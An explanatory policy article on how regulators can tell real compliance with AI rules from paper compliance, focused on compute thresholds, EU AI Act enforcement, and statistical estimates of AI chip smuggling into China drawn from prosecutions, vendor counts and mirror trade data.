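# How regulators can tell whether AI rules change behaviour or only the paperwork

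## What paper compliance is and why AI rules are prone to it

Paper compliance means meeting a rule's documented requirements while the behaviour the rule was meant to change continues. A factory can keep a perfect logbook of filter changes that never happened. Paper compliance can also occur without forgery, as when a company sincerely writes the policy, appoints the committee and holds the reviews, but still ships the same product on the same day it would have without them. Researchers who study how companies handle AI ethics use the term "symbolic compliance". In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of such research, the term covers structures, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator without materially altering practice or risk.

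Rules on AI are new. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In both cases officials act on things they can see, such as a chip's specifications, a shipping document or a published safety framework. They mostly cannot see what they want to influence, which is who is building a powerful model, with what hardware, and how carefully. A company can meet the visible requirements without changing its behaviour, and a regulator who looks only at the files will not notice.

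### What regulators can measure

Most of the specific numbers in AI rules concern compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal values using a huge body of data. Developers count the total arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two decimal numbers, for instance, is one FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

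Hardware needs a unit of speed. Because AI chips differ a good deal, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications on paper.

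An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so ten thousand of them at full speed would need about six days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips run well below full speed in real training runs, so a few weeks is more realistic.

Regulators like to target compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, as Ansari (2026) puts it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of power-hungry machines, and compute is excludable because a government can keep chips from a buyer. Data and algorithms are much worse targets because anyone who has them can copy them. But compute is only a stand-in for what regulators care about, and so is whatever officials measure under each of the four main kinds of AI rule.

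A compute threshold is a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a model or its developer falls under extra legal duties. The EU AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. Above that number, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. The threshold uses FLOP as a proxy for capability, but the proxy is becoming less reliable. Ansari notes that the threshold is fixed while the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that better algorithms get more out of each operation.

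Under chip export controls, officials look at a chip's performance and the buyer named on the paperwork, but what matters is who ends up using the chips and for what. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls and requires a licence before certain chips go to certain countries or users. Ansari points out that the controls depend on officials being able to verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but don't give them the means to do either.

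Restrictions on access or deployment forbid a use or keep a product off a market. The AI Act, for example, bans manipulative systems and certain forms of social scoring. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement. An official can check whether a product is on sale under its own name, but that doesn't show whether people are still using it or something equivalent.

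Duties to publish and report are the clearest case, because the thing measured is a document. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The AI Office oversees these duties too. They applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate the models themselves and order corrections. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that it can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

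### Four responses to the same rule

Suppose a government requires a licence to export chips above a certain speed to a certain country, and grants few licences. Buyers and sellers can respond in four ways.

They can really change. The buyers go without, and train smaller models or none.

Companies can lawfully redesign their products around a rule's wording. Nvidia built a downgraded chip, the H20, to fit under the American export thresholds, according to IFP, a US think tank. This kind of redesign undermines a rule meant to hold back the buyer's AI industry, but not one meant only to keep the fastest chips at home.

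The third possibility is displacement, in which the activity moves to another place, firm or form because of the rule. The buyer might rent the same fast chips in a data centre in a third country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists renting capacity in other jurisdictions as a way around checks that rely on tracing shipments. Whether such renting is legal depends on how far the rule reaches.

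Finally, there is concealment, in which the fast chips still go to the banned buyer under false papers. US prosecutors allege that defendants in one chip case set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.

Recorded exports of fast chips to that country fall in every case, so the licensing file looks much the same. Regulators need information from outside the file to tell the responses apart.

The line between redesign and concealment is also less clear than it looks. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) sorts taxpayers' responses by attitude. Some pay willingly and some grudgingly, and both count here as real change. Others evade. The rest have lawyers change the form of a transaction until it falls outside the rule, which McBarnet calls creative compliance. When British employers paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance contributions, the government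 extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange. Employers then switched to fine wine, which also converts quickly into cash but is not traded on such an exchange. Nobody can be sure whether such a scheme is legal until a court rules on it, and many schemes survive only because nobody challenges them. An agency cannot penalise a firm until it has defeated the firm's claim that it complied.

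### Visible plus hidden

Total activity is, by definition, the sum of visible activity, which the regulator's records capture, and hidden activity, which they miss. Activity can be hidden in this sense without being secret, as when a developer openly moves a training run to another country and the regulator's records cover only its own country.

Take a rule that seems to work well. Recorded activity falls from 100 units to 40.

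| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible activity | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Hidden activity | 0 | 45 | +45 |
| Total activity | 100 | 85 | −15 |

The regulator reports a fall of 60%. The true fall is 15%. Dividing the rise in hidden activity by the fall in visible activity gives the displacement ratio, here 45/60, or 75%: three quarters of what vanished from the records carried on elsewhere. At 0% the whole visible fall is real, at 100% the rule has stopped nothing, and above 100% it has made the total worse. (Strictly, the ratio measures everything that went out of sight, whether by relocation or by concealment.)

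Climate economists use the same formula. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the fall inside them. For the Kyoto Protocol, one model gave a rate of 10.5%, while another gave between 25% and 130% depending on its assumptions. The IPCC thought the high end unlikely in practice, partly because transport costs and local market conditions keep heavy industry where it is. That reasoning applies less well to AI, because a server full of AI chips costs more than a sports car but fits on a pallet, and renting one remotely involves no transport.

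The before-and-after comparison also assumes that activity would have stayed at 100 without the rule. In a fast-growing industry, the counterfactual (what would have happened without the rule) is seldom the same as last year's level. If visible activity would otherwise have grown to 150, the rule cut visible activity by 110 and total activity by 65, and the displacement ratio is 45/110, about 41%. If the industry was shrinking and visible activity would have fallen to 85 anyway, the rule pushed 45 units out of sight and stopped nothing, and the ratio is 100%. The four observed numbers are the same under all three counterfactuals, so they can't show which ratio is right.

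Preventing crime in one place does not always displace it to another, and partial displacement can still leave less crime overall. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which advises American police forces, gives the example of a project that prevents 100 crimes in one area and adds 50 in another, a net reduction of 50 crimes. Sometimes crime falls in neighbouring areas as well, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. The Center also cites a 2008 review of crime-prevention projects in which evaluators saw displacement in 26% of the instances where they looked for it and diffusion in 27%. Those evaluators could count crimes in nearby areas, but regulators often have no comparable records for AI. The finding is therefore a reason not to assume displacement, but not much of a guide to its size. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* introduced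 a technique that attributes growth elsewhere to displacement only if activity fell in the place the measure targeted.

### Why counting cases settles little

Regulators and journalists often judge a rule by its cases: seizures, fines, prosecutions. The number of cases is a product:

cases found = violations × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all violations that authorities or journalists find. A record of zero cases could mean that there were no violations, or that there were a thousand and none were found.

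A rise in prosecutions is also hard to interpret. Suppose authorities bring 10 cases one year and 20 the next. Violations may have doubled from 100 to 200 while the detection rate stayed at 10%, or they may have fallen from 100 to 80 while better investigators raised the detection rate to 25%. In the second case, the rule is working even though prosecutions have doubled.

The number of cases in a database also depends on how many are reported. Underwood (2023), in *Using seizure data to measure the scope and scale of organized crime*, illustrates this with three imaginary countries that each report 50 seizures of smuggled goods. Country A has 250 illegal shipments, seizes 20% and reports every seizure. Country B has 500, also seizes 20%, and reports half of its seizures. Country C has 1,000, seizes 50%, and reports only 10% of its seizures because it does not want to look like a smuggling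 hub. Country C seizes the largest share of shipments and has four times as much smuggling as Country A, but the database shows the same number of seizures for both. Nobody knows the seizure and reporting rates for AI chips, which is one reason why estimates of smuggled chips come as wide ranges.

### Where the idea comes from

The modern study of paper compliance began in sociology with Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argued that it is normal. In their account, organisations adopt departments, programmes and procedures largely because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. When the formal structure gets in the way of the work, the organisation separates the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, managers stop looking closely, and "data on technical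 performance are eliminated or rendered invisible". In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients but avoid information on cure rates. Staff keep up the formal structure in good faith and improvise the real work around it.

Their theory also predicts paper compliance where an organisation's output is hard to judge, because the organisation then depends on confidence maintained through ceremony rather than on performance. AI safety is hard to judge. The UN Scientific Advisory Board writes that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier models cannot reliably verify them to outside parties.

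In 1992 the sociologist Lauren Edelman applied the argument to law. US civil rights law forbade employers to discriminate but did not clearly define discrimination. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, employers therefore had to work out the meaning themselves and measure their own compliance.

Edelman and McBarnet identify opposite risks, and AI lawmakers face both. Vague duties let firms define success for themselves, which was Edelman's concern. McBarnet found that the more rigid a definition or threshold is, the easier it is for firms to fit just outside it. One remedy McBarnet describes is to replace detailed rules with broad principles that put substance above form, but that brings back much of the vagueness. AI rules include both vague duties and precise thresholds. A duty to "take measures against loss of human control" is open to almost any reading,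 while a developer can avoid a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by staying under it.

Self-reporting makes both problems worse. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check whether a developer's compute figure is accurate or whether the developer disclosed every relevant training run.

There is only a little direct evidence of how this plays out inside companies. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), practitioners sorted regulatory requirements by impact and effort. They rated telling users that they are dealing with an AI and keeping a human in charge as high-impact. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management, which mainly serve auditors and regulators, as high-effort and low-impact, and the study warns that this kind of work gets superficial treatment. The ranking records opinions, not what staff later did. Still,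 it is a concern that practitioners see the least value in the requirements regulators rely on most. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, suggests that firms with large compliance departments may simply be better at managing appearances. That argument is theoretical, and it is just as plausible that a firm that spends heavily on compliance also takes the risks seriously.

Meyer and Rowan also observed that accreditors, boards and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value, because real inspection is disruptive and can embarrass everyone involved. In the EU, staffing is a constraint too. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so it will probably read documents far more often than it tests models.

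## Estimating chip smuggling from known cases and the black market

Smugglers don't report how many AI chips they move, so analysts estimate the number from indirect evidence. Outside China, prosecutors and journalists sometimes learn how a batch of chips left the legal supply chain. Inside China, reporters find sellers offering chips that nobody could have exported there legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) uses both kinds of evidence and estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

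The study covers only chips that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Each smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so counting diverted chips should give about the same total as counting resold ones. Epoch AI runs each count as a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates the total. The median is the middle result, and 90% of the results fall inside the interval. Most of the inputs are the analysts' own judgments, so the interval reflects how unsure they are and is not comparable to a poll's margin of error.

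### From alleged cases to a total

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI first gathered allegations from indictments and investigative reporting, left out attempts known to have failed, and converted each case into H100 equivalents (H100e). The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the H100e: the alleged diversion of servers made by the US company Supermicro (141,000) and the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider (111,000). The smallest case involves a college student and six A100s, an older chip, which count as 1.9 H100e.

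Since cases found equal violations times the detection rate, dividing the list by the detection rate should give the total. Epoch AI's median rate is about 25%:

282,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1,128,000 H100e

But Epoch AI's median from this route is only about 530,000, less than half as much. Most of the gap comes from discounts it applies before dividing. It assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate (90% interval 61–94%), and it discounts the two big cases individually. Prosecutors put the Supermicro scheme at $2.5 billion but say explicitly only that $510 million of servers reached China, so Epoch AI lets the diverted amount vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker, so it lets that number vary from zero to 50,000 chips.

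Taking the middle of those two ranges leaves about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. With 30,000 for the other ten cases, the total falls to about 191,000. Multiplying by 80% gives 153,000, and dividing that by 25% gives 612,000. The remaining difference from 530,000 probably comes from the shapes of the distributions, because the median of many simulated results need not match a single calculation from the middle values.

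| Detection rate | Total from the raw list (282,000) | Total after discounts (153,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

The study's main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10–60%. Over the wider range, the hand calculation gives totals from 191,000 to 1.53 million H100e. Epoch AI's own interval for the diversion route is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone is enough to produce nearly all of the spread. The total is most sensitive to the detection rate when that rate is low. Raising the assumed rate from 10% to 20% cuts the total by 765,000 H100e, while raising it from 60% to 80% cuts it by only 64,000.

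### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI based its detection rate on those for other offences, mainly tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers chip diversion more like financial fraud than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat exporter can often work out what the exporter sold before, whereas police who intercept a drug shipment find only that shipment.

That argument is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but a much weaker reason to settle on 25%. Tax agencies can learn how much their ordinary work misses by auditing a random sample of taxpayers in depth, whereas chip analysts have no such sample. The rates may also measure different things. Epoch AI needs the share of smuggled compute that has come to light, which can be very different from the share of smugglers caught. If big schemes attract more attention than small ones, investigators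 could find 10% of the smugglers and half of the chips.

The rate also changes over time, because cases surface late. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), white-collar defence lawyer David Rybicki says that most of these investigations take years to develop. Some of the smuggling of 2025 will therefore come to light only in 2027 or later, and the share that has surfaced will rise even without more enforcement. Enforcement may well increase too. Gerut reports that the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce devoted to export controls.

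### Counting the sellers

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

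The resale route turns such reports into a total in two steps:

chips smuggled = (vendors × chips per vendor) ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

For 2024, Epoch AI puts the number of vendors between 38 and 150 and the yearly volume per vendor between 204 and 12,000 chips. It takes both ranges from the model behind *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors, with an interval of 57–96%, and that the rest go to companies that arrange their own smuggling and never deal with the open market.

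For a rough estimate, we can take the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, which gives about 75 vendors with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000. Epoch AI's final figure for 2024, which also draws on the diversion route, is 169,000 chips.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 vendors because reporters had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's downgraded chip for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in those months, almost $400 million of it through one seller, Gate of the Era.

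Over both years, the resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because a few sellers moving 12,000 chips a year outweigh dozens moving 200, and nobody knows how many large sellers exist. The reported volumes come from the minority of vendors who agreed to talk, and they had reason to exaggerate to impress customers. A batch that passes through three brokers may also appear in all three's figures. Exaggeration and double counting would make the estimate too high, while missing the sellers who avoid journalists would make it too low.

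### Putting the two together

| Route | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The two methods agree fairly well, but each interval spans a factor of nine or ten, so the intervals would overlap unless one of the methods were badly wrong.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging simulated results from each route, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging makes the combined median higher than the two medians alone would suggest. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and one extreme result pulls up the average of any pair it belongs to. A simple average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, is 615,000, and the extra weight on diversion should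 push it lower. At least 45,000 H100e of the headline figure therefore comes from the way Epoch AI combined the routes.

Averaging also narrows the interval because it assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated. That is partly true, since the largest diversion cases are based on a court case and apparently missing inventory, while the resale figures are based on interviews with sellers. But if Epoch AI had treated the two estimates as rival answers, one of which might be wrong, the combined interval would have stayed about as wide as the originals. Particular caution is warranted at the low end, because Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000 H100e, yet its own simulation gives at least a 5% chance of a lower total.

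### Two other estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large quantities directly from server builders or chip makers, and send part of the stock to China.

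The think tank also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated a quantity, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. Applied to all the listings, those averages imply around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. One batch can appear under several sellers' names, and a seller can list chips before having any. The listings also show the stock on sale in one month, while the 140,000 is a yearly flow, and the two could differ widely depending on how quickly chips sell. The search is still evidence that the market was large and open.

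*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added its own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024. It estimated a total of 452,000 H100e of smuggled compute, with an interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. It also estimated that China had legally bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign chips since 2020, which would mean China acquired nearly as much compute illegally as legally.

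| Estimate (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The CNAS row is lower than 140,000 because Epoch AI converted the chips into H100e using CNAS's assumption that about a third were A100s, each equal to less than a third of an H100e. ChinaTalk counted every chip as one H100e. Much of the remaining disagreement is also about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes more H100s and H200s in 2024, and for 2025 it assumes that about half the chips were B200s or B300s, newer models with around two and a half times the computing power of an H100. Epoch AI's total is about 23% above the sum of the other two when counted in chips, and 47% above when counted in H100e.

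The three estimates are within a factor of one and a half of each other, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS estimate, Epoch AI's resale route uses the vendor ranges from the CNAS model, and all three depend on the same few newspaper investigations. Their agreement shows mainly that analysts who start from the same evidence reach similar estimates.

ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 is also a rare example of how fragile these numbers are. Its median rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges in March 2026, although the number of chips smuggled in 2025 had not changed. An estimate that correctly accounted for undetected smuggling would change less, because it would already assume that large cases would turn up.

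These totals don't measure how much useful work the chips do. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, although engineers outside the company may be able to keep them running. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how much of the hardware can run in large clusters.

### Prosecutions since the estimate

New cases offer a partial check on Epoch AI's list, because some involve smuggling that ended before the study came out. The largest is from Los Angeles. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer business, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of export-controlled servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) sets out the prosecutors'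 account, which has not been proven. In 2023 and 2024 Lui and others allegedly bought servers through EarthMade Computer, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user documents, and re-exported them to China. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one transaction Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that they had gone to a buyer in China.

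Neither Lui nor EarthMade appears on Epoch AI's list. Two cases that are on it work out at $25,000 per H100, and at that price $300 million buys about 12,000 H100e. With an assumed detection rate of 25%, about 460,000 H100e of smuggling remained undiscovered after the discounts, and with a rate of 80%, about 38,000 did. Finding 12,000 in the next five months is compatible with either rate. New cases totalling more than 38,000 H100e, all from 2025 or earlier, would rule out the high detection rates, which is a reason to keep the list up to date.

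The smaller prosecutions show how far a headline value can be from the number of chips that arrived.

| Case | Headline figure | Chips or servers said to have reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | $3.89 million in payments | 400 A100s (126 H100e) |
| Hao Global, Houston | $160 million of chips, exported or attempted | 1,776 H100s |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million order for 750 servers, then an order for 500 more | None: both orders failed |
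| Lui, Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers | No chip count in public reports |
| Nine defendants, Taiwan | 130 servers | 74 servers |

In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that two men used a fake property company to export the A100s through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, according to Gerut. For Houston, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives the $160 million figure, while Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that reached China, according to a plea deal. At $25,000 each, those would cost about $44 million. The orders by Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly named false end users in Thailand, and the first fell through because of one company's compliance checks. That case should be included when counting smuggling attempts, but as zero when counting chips that reached China.

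In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro staff. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers were allegedly exported, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly to China and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Those 56 are 43% of the 130 servers, but this isn't an interception rate for smuggling in general, because it describes only a group that prosecutors had already caught. Groups that nobody has caught may have lost no servers.

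By 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. One is the Supermicro case, in which a contractor has pleaded guilty, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). In one of the five, a court excluded key evidence. Dennis adds up four of the cases to get about $974 million. That sum combines servers that prosecutors say reached China, the full value of an alleged scheme, attempted exports and wire payments, so it doesn't measure any single quantity and can't replace the case-by-case count in H100e.

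### Could the overlap between lists replace the guess?

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a pond face a similar problem, and they have a way to estimate the detection rate from the data. They catch n₁ fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch n₂ fish and count the m that carry a mark. If the marked fish have mixed evenly with the rest, the marked share of the second catch should equal the marked share of the pond. So m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, and the total is

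N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. If researchers mark 100 fish in a pond, and 20 of the 80 fish in a second catch have marks, the pond holds about 400 fish. The first catch therefore found about 25% of them, and this rate comes from the pond's own data rather than from another pond. Researchers also use the method to estimate numbers of people, with two lists of names in place of two catches.

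Press investigations and court cases look like two samples of smuggling schemes. If reporters had already found a quarter of the schemes that prosecutors later charged, they probably find about a quarter of all schemes.

The first obstacle is m, because nobody knows which cases are on both lists. One broker on Epoch AI's list is known only as "William", a name he gave himself, so an analyst can't tell whether he also appears in an indictment. The Financial Times figure of $1 billion for April to July 2025 has the same problem. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May of that year. The newspaper mentioned Supermicro repeatedly, but it also mentioned Dell and Asus, and Epoch AI could not establish how much of the hardware was the same. Treating dollars as fish, and ignoring that black-market prices are higher than the manufacturer's, the formula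 gives:

| Share of the $510 million that the newspaper had also counted | m | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All | $510 million | $1 billion |
| Half | $255 million | $2 billion |
| A tenth | $51 million | $10 billion |

The evidence fits any of these rows, and the totals differ as much as they do between detection rates of 10% and 100%.

Even if the lists were matched perfectly, the formula would be reliable only if they were independent, meaning that a scheme's appearance on one must not make it more or less likely to appear on the other. But journalists read court filings, investigators read newspapers, and both are more likely to notice large, careless schemes than small, careful ones. Suppose that 100 schemes exist, reporters find 30 and prosecutors find 20. Independent lists would share about six schemes, and the formula would correctly give a total of 100. If prosecutors had followed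 up press stories and the lists shared 15, it would give 40. Dependence can also make the total too high, for instance if reporters avoid stories that prosecutors have already made public.

Analysts can't tell from two lists which of these is happening. Epidemiologists who count hidden cases of disease often add a third list, because the overlaps among three show whether any two share more cases than chance would predict. For chips, a third list might come from customs seizures in transit countries such as Malaysia. It would help only if all three lists identified shipments in the same way, such as by serial number, so that analysts could recognise chips that appeared on more than one list.

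## Comparing trade and inventory records that should agree

Capture–recapture needs two lists that identify the same shipments. Foreign trade already produces something close to that, because a server shipped from one country to another should appear in both countries' customs records. An exporter can lie to one customs office, but someone else files the import entry and would have to tell a matching lie to a different government for the records to agree.

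Importers of smuggled AI chips often have no reason to misreport them. A seller in Malaysia who sends controlled chips to China without permission breaks American law and, since July 2025, usually Malaysian law too. Dealers in China can trade the same chips legally, though they would be in trouble for sneaking them past Chinese customs. China's record of an illegal shipment may therefore be the more accurate one.

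### Mirror statistics

Economists call such a pair of figures mirror statistics, and the simplest way to compare them is by subtraction:

mirror gap = imports recorded by the buyer's country − exports recorded by the seller's country

Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match exactly, even when everyone reports honestly. Customs offices generally include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, which makes the import figure several per cent higher. Importing countries also tend to record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A server made in Malaysia and sold to China through a dealer in Singapore can therefore appear as a Malaysian export to Singapore and a Chinese import from Malaysia. Goods in transit may not appear in the exports of the country they pass through. Customs codes are also broad. The international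 heading for computers, 8471, covers laptops as well as AI servers, so a gap under that heading may not involve AI chips.

In 2004 the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei found a way round most of these problems in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, a study of missing imports in China. Product by product, they compared the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded. Traders had a motive to understate their goods on the Chinese side, where they paid the import taxes. Fisman and Wei then looked at whether the gap was wider for products that China taxed more heavily:

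ln(Hong Kong's exports) − ln(China's imports) = α + β × tax rate

Their estimate of β was about 3, so each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% wider. Suppose Hong Kong records $100 million of exports of each of two products, and China taxes one at 20% and the other at 30%. If China records $80 million of imports of the first product, the estimate implies that it records about $59 million of the second.

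The overall size of the gap matters little in this design, because freight costs and transit trade go into α and distort β only if they are larger for heavily taxed products. Fisman and Wei also found that a product's gap was smaller when similar products carried higher taxes. This is what we would expect if traders were declaring high-tax goods as similar low-tax ones, because the misdeclared goods would raise the recorded imports of the low-tax products.

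### The gap between Malaysia and China

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, applies the subtraction to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The exporter's record is the smaller one here, by $3.2 billion, whereas the importer's was smaller in the Hong Kong study. One would expect this if the people hiding the trade were on the Malaysian side. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

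Freight can't explain a gap of that size. Even a generous allowance of 10% would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to just $0.66 billion.

Servers made in Malaysia and sold through a third country are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, cites reports that the server maker Wiwynn began mass production in the Malaysian state of Johor in 2023, and that a new Super Micro plant there was shipping by the end of 2024, with an output of up to 5,000 racks a month. If a rack of ordinary servers costs $100,000, the whole gap equals 32,000 racks, or six to seven months of the Super Micro plant's maximum output. China makes many ordinary servers itself, so it would be odd for it to buy that many from Johor. But Epoch AI also notes that China legally imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before the 2025 ban, and any that arrived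 inside Malaysian-made servers would be in the Chinese figure too.

Transit is a different kind of explanation for a mismatch, because it can produce one without any falsified records even when the shipment is illegal. A server that crosses a Malaysian free trade zone on its way to China may never enter Malaysia's export figures. The shipment is still a violation if the server contains controlled chips and has no American licence.

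Smuggling is probably the main reason for the gap. The route matches the one US prosecutors allege in several cases, including the Lui case, and honest exporters would have to sell on a very large scale through third countries to produce the same numbers. But the gap doesn't show who sent the goods or how much of the $3.2 billion was controlled hardware. At $25,000 per H100, the full amount would buy about 128,000 chips, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling.

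The gap also misses some smuggling. If the exporter and importer both openly declare controlled chips to their own customs offices, the gap is zero. Chips that enter China under a false label, or from Hong Kong, don't show up in the Malaysian comparison either.

A record from the manufacturer would help, but published accounts don't show where the chips go. Nvidia reports revenue by billing location and does not have to disclose the chips' physical destination (TrendForce, 2025). The volume arriving in Malaysia doesn't reveal much either. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building data centres rapidly in those years, and either a data-centre boom or a smuggling hub would produce a surge in imports.

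### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Shippers must also give 30 days' notice, according to Chinascope, a digest of Chinese-language news.

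The rule makes mirror statistics more useful, because transit is no longer a legitimate reason for a controlled chip to be missing from the Malaysian paperwork. Analysts can also compare the gap before and after the rule, but they have to calculate it month by month, because the two-year total combines about eighteen months before the rule with fewer than six after it.

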